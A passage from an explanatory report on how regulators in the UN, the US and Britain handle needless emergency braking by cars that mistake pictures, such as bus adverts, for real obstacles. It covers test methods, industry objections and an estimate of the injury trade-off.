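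| UN regulation on automated driving | An audit of the maker's safety case, track and road tests, and reports from service | A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 |

The track tests for false braking use real objects or three-dimensional stand-ins. Steel plates and guard rails are classic problems for radar, and parked cars test whether the system can work out the car's own path. None of these tests checks whether a camera can tell a picture from the real thing. A road test may take the car past an advert by chance, but a misreading would barely affect the result of the European speed test. A car could read a lottery number on a bus as a speed limit for a few hundred metres and still have the correct limit for well over 90% of the distance.

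The UN regulation on automated driving could cover pictures even though it doesn't mention them, because the maker has to identify hazards and justify how it handles them. This approach is more flexible than a fixed test, but it depends on the auditor thinking to ask about pictures, such as adverts on buses.

The UN has been working on false braking in ordinary cars since at least 2020. *UN R152* (2020), an adopted proposal from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts these rules, improved the appendix on false reactions. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 152 de las Naciones Unidas* (2024) gives the text with amendments that took effect in September 2023. According to UNECE's *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), France reopened the subject after a fatal crash in Paris and hundreds of reports to its market surveillance authority. The carmakers' association replied that a driver can suppress unwanted braking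 by pressing the accelerator, and noted that the car in the Paris crash was travelling at 140 km/h in a city.

According to UNECE's *Advanced Emergency Braking and Lane Departure Warning Systems* (2026), the working party was due to hear the results of a French workshop that January. Amendments to Regulation 152 were still under discussion in June, when a document listed by GlobalAutoRegs gave comments from Australia and the industry on road grip and the timing of warnings.

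Testers could cheaply add a poster test by parking a bus beside the lane with a life-size figure printed on its side and applying the same 0.25 g limit. But makers would soon train their systems on the official poster. Using a new picture for every test would prevent this, but different cars would then face different tests, and a maker whose car failed could reasonably complain.

Simulation would let testers use thousands of pictures. NHTSA rejects virtual tests for now in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), because it can't yet be sure that they represent real roads or match the results of real cars. It also prefers to buy test cars anonymously, whereas a simulation might require access to a maker's proprietary software. These are good reasons not to base a pass or fail on simulation alone, but testers could still use a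 few printed adverts on a track.

### How many needless stops are too many

The American standard requires cars to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 80 km/h without help from the driver, and at up to 100 km/h with some braking by the driver. Porsche and Volkswagen told NHTSA that this doubles the closing speed at which UN Regulation 152 requires cars to avoid contact, and could cause premature or unnecessary braking. To stop in time from a higher speed, a car has to decide while the object is further away, when it is harder to tell a van from a picture of one.

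NHTSA answered that a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid had already avoided every collision with stopped and slower-moving vehicles in the agency's tests. It also concluded from the comments that makers mainly limit false alarms by making their systems less responsive at high speed. The Corolla's results show that the required stops are possible, but not how often the same car brakes for no reason on ordinary roads, which was the makers' concern.

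Ford said an internal study in Germany had found more rear-end crashes when emergency braking acted at closing speeds above 60 km/h. NHTSA could not assess this because Ford supplied no data. The regulator added that if every vehicle had a compliant system, there would plausibly be no crash. That may eventually be true, and emergency braking in the second car did prevent a crash near the Hungarian tunnel. But old cars will share the road with new ones for decades, and the standard does not cover heavy lorries.

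Trucks have the same problem. Land Line's *NHTSA* describes a federal investigation, open since May 2023, into 18 complaints that Freightliner trucks braked with no obstacle in the road, sometimes stopping completely in the lane.

The argument for accepting some needless stops is that emergency braking prevents crashes. NHTSA expects the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year. Suppose the standard made cars brake hard without reason one extra time per million miles, that 1% of those stops caused a rear-end crash, and that a quarter of the crashes injured someone. That would be 3 million stops, 30,000 crashes and 7,500 injuries a year, less than a third of the injuries the standard is expected to prevent.

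On these assumptions, one extra stop per 310,000 miles or so would cause as many injuries as the braking prevents. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would experience one every 24 years. That rate would wipe out the whole reduction in injuries, though not in deaths, and most owners would never notice it. Needless stops can therefore be too common to accept even if they annoy no one. The result depends heavily on the assumed 1%, which Ford's unpublished study might have helped to estimate.

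The standard also forbids a control that switches the system off, with narrow exceptions such as police vehicles and towing. An owner whose car braked for the same billboard every morning could not turn emergency braking off for that stretch of road. The Dutch drivers' association suggests turning it off in crowded traffic.

Carmakers challenged the standard in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, published on 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposes moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. In early tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The carmakers' association welcomed the proposal but still says the standard would make driving unpredictable and erratic, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis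 proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking. If makers sorted this data by cause, with pictures as a separate category, they could report how often pictures trigger false braking, a rate that can't be worked out from public complaints. But makers have an interest in emphasising false alarms, so the regulator would need the underlying recordings as well as the totals.

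### A careful driver and a film poster

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Lewis (2026), in *Driverless cars in London*, traces this benchmark to a 2022 government paper and notes that it is stricter than matching the average driver. The Act also makes a company responsible for how an authorised car drives and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

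A careful and competent driver would not make an emergency stop for a film advert on a bus, so one such stop would count against the car if the benchmark applied to each decision. If the benchmark applies to overall safety, a car that occasionally stops for an advert could still meet it by hitting fewer people. The wording about a level of safety favours the second interpretation, which is also more sensible because no driver gets every decision right. But it does not settle how a regulator should treat a mistake that humans hardly ever make and that a whole fleet may repeat.

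Years before he told the story of the bus advert, McDermid said in the University of York's *Expert Reaction* (2018) that there were no good frameworks for assessing the safety of self-driving systems, especially those that learn. He was writing after a self-driving car killed a woman in Arizona. He wanted companies to report and analyse incidents, as aviation does, and regulators to agree on what data a car should record. Such data would have settled the questions about his bus example, including whether the car reacted to the actors or to the bus.

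Researchers at York, in a programme that McDermid directed, have since published methods for building the missing argument. One of them, AMLAS (2021), takes a machine-learning component through six stages, from defining its role in the car's safety to checking it after integration. For a pedestrian detector, the developer would start with the vehicle's hazards, including needless braking, and derive the detector's requirements from them. Those requirements would determine which adverts the training data must contain. People outside the training team would then test the detector on images that weren't used to train it, and the final stage would be to check that it still met its requirements inside the car.

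The method makes gaps easier to find because each claim must come with evidence. A reviewer who reads "the detector distinguishes people from pictures" can ask how many pictures were tested, on what surfaces and in what light. But the method can't identify a hazard that nobody thought of, and a safety case that omits one may look complete to everyone who worked on it. Outside reviewers and reports of other companies' failures help more in finding such hazards than another million miles of driving on familiar streets.
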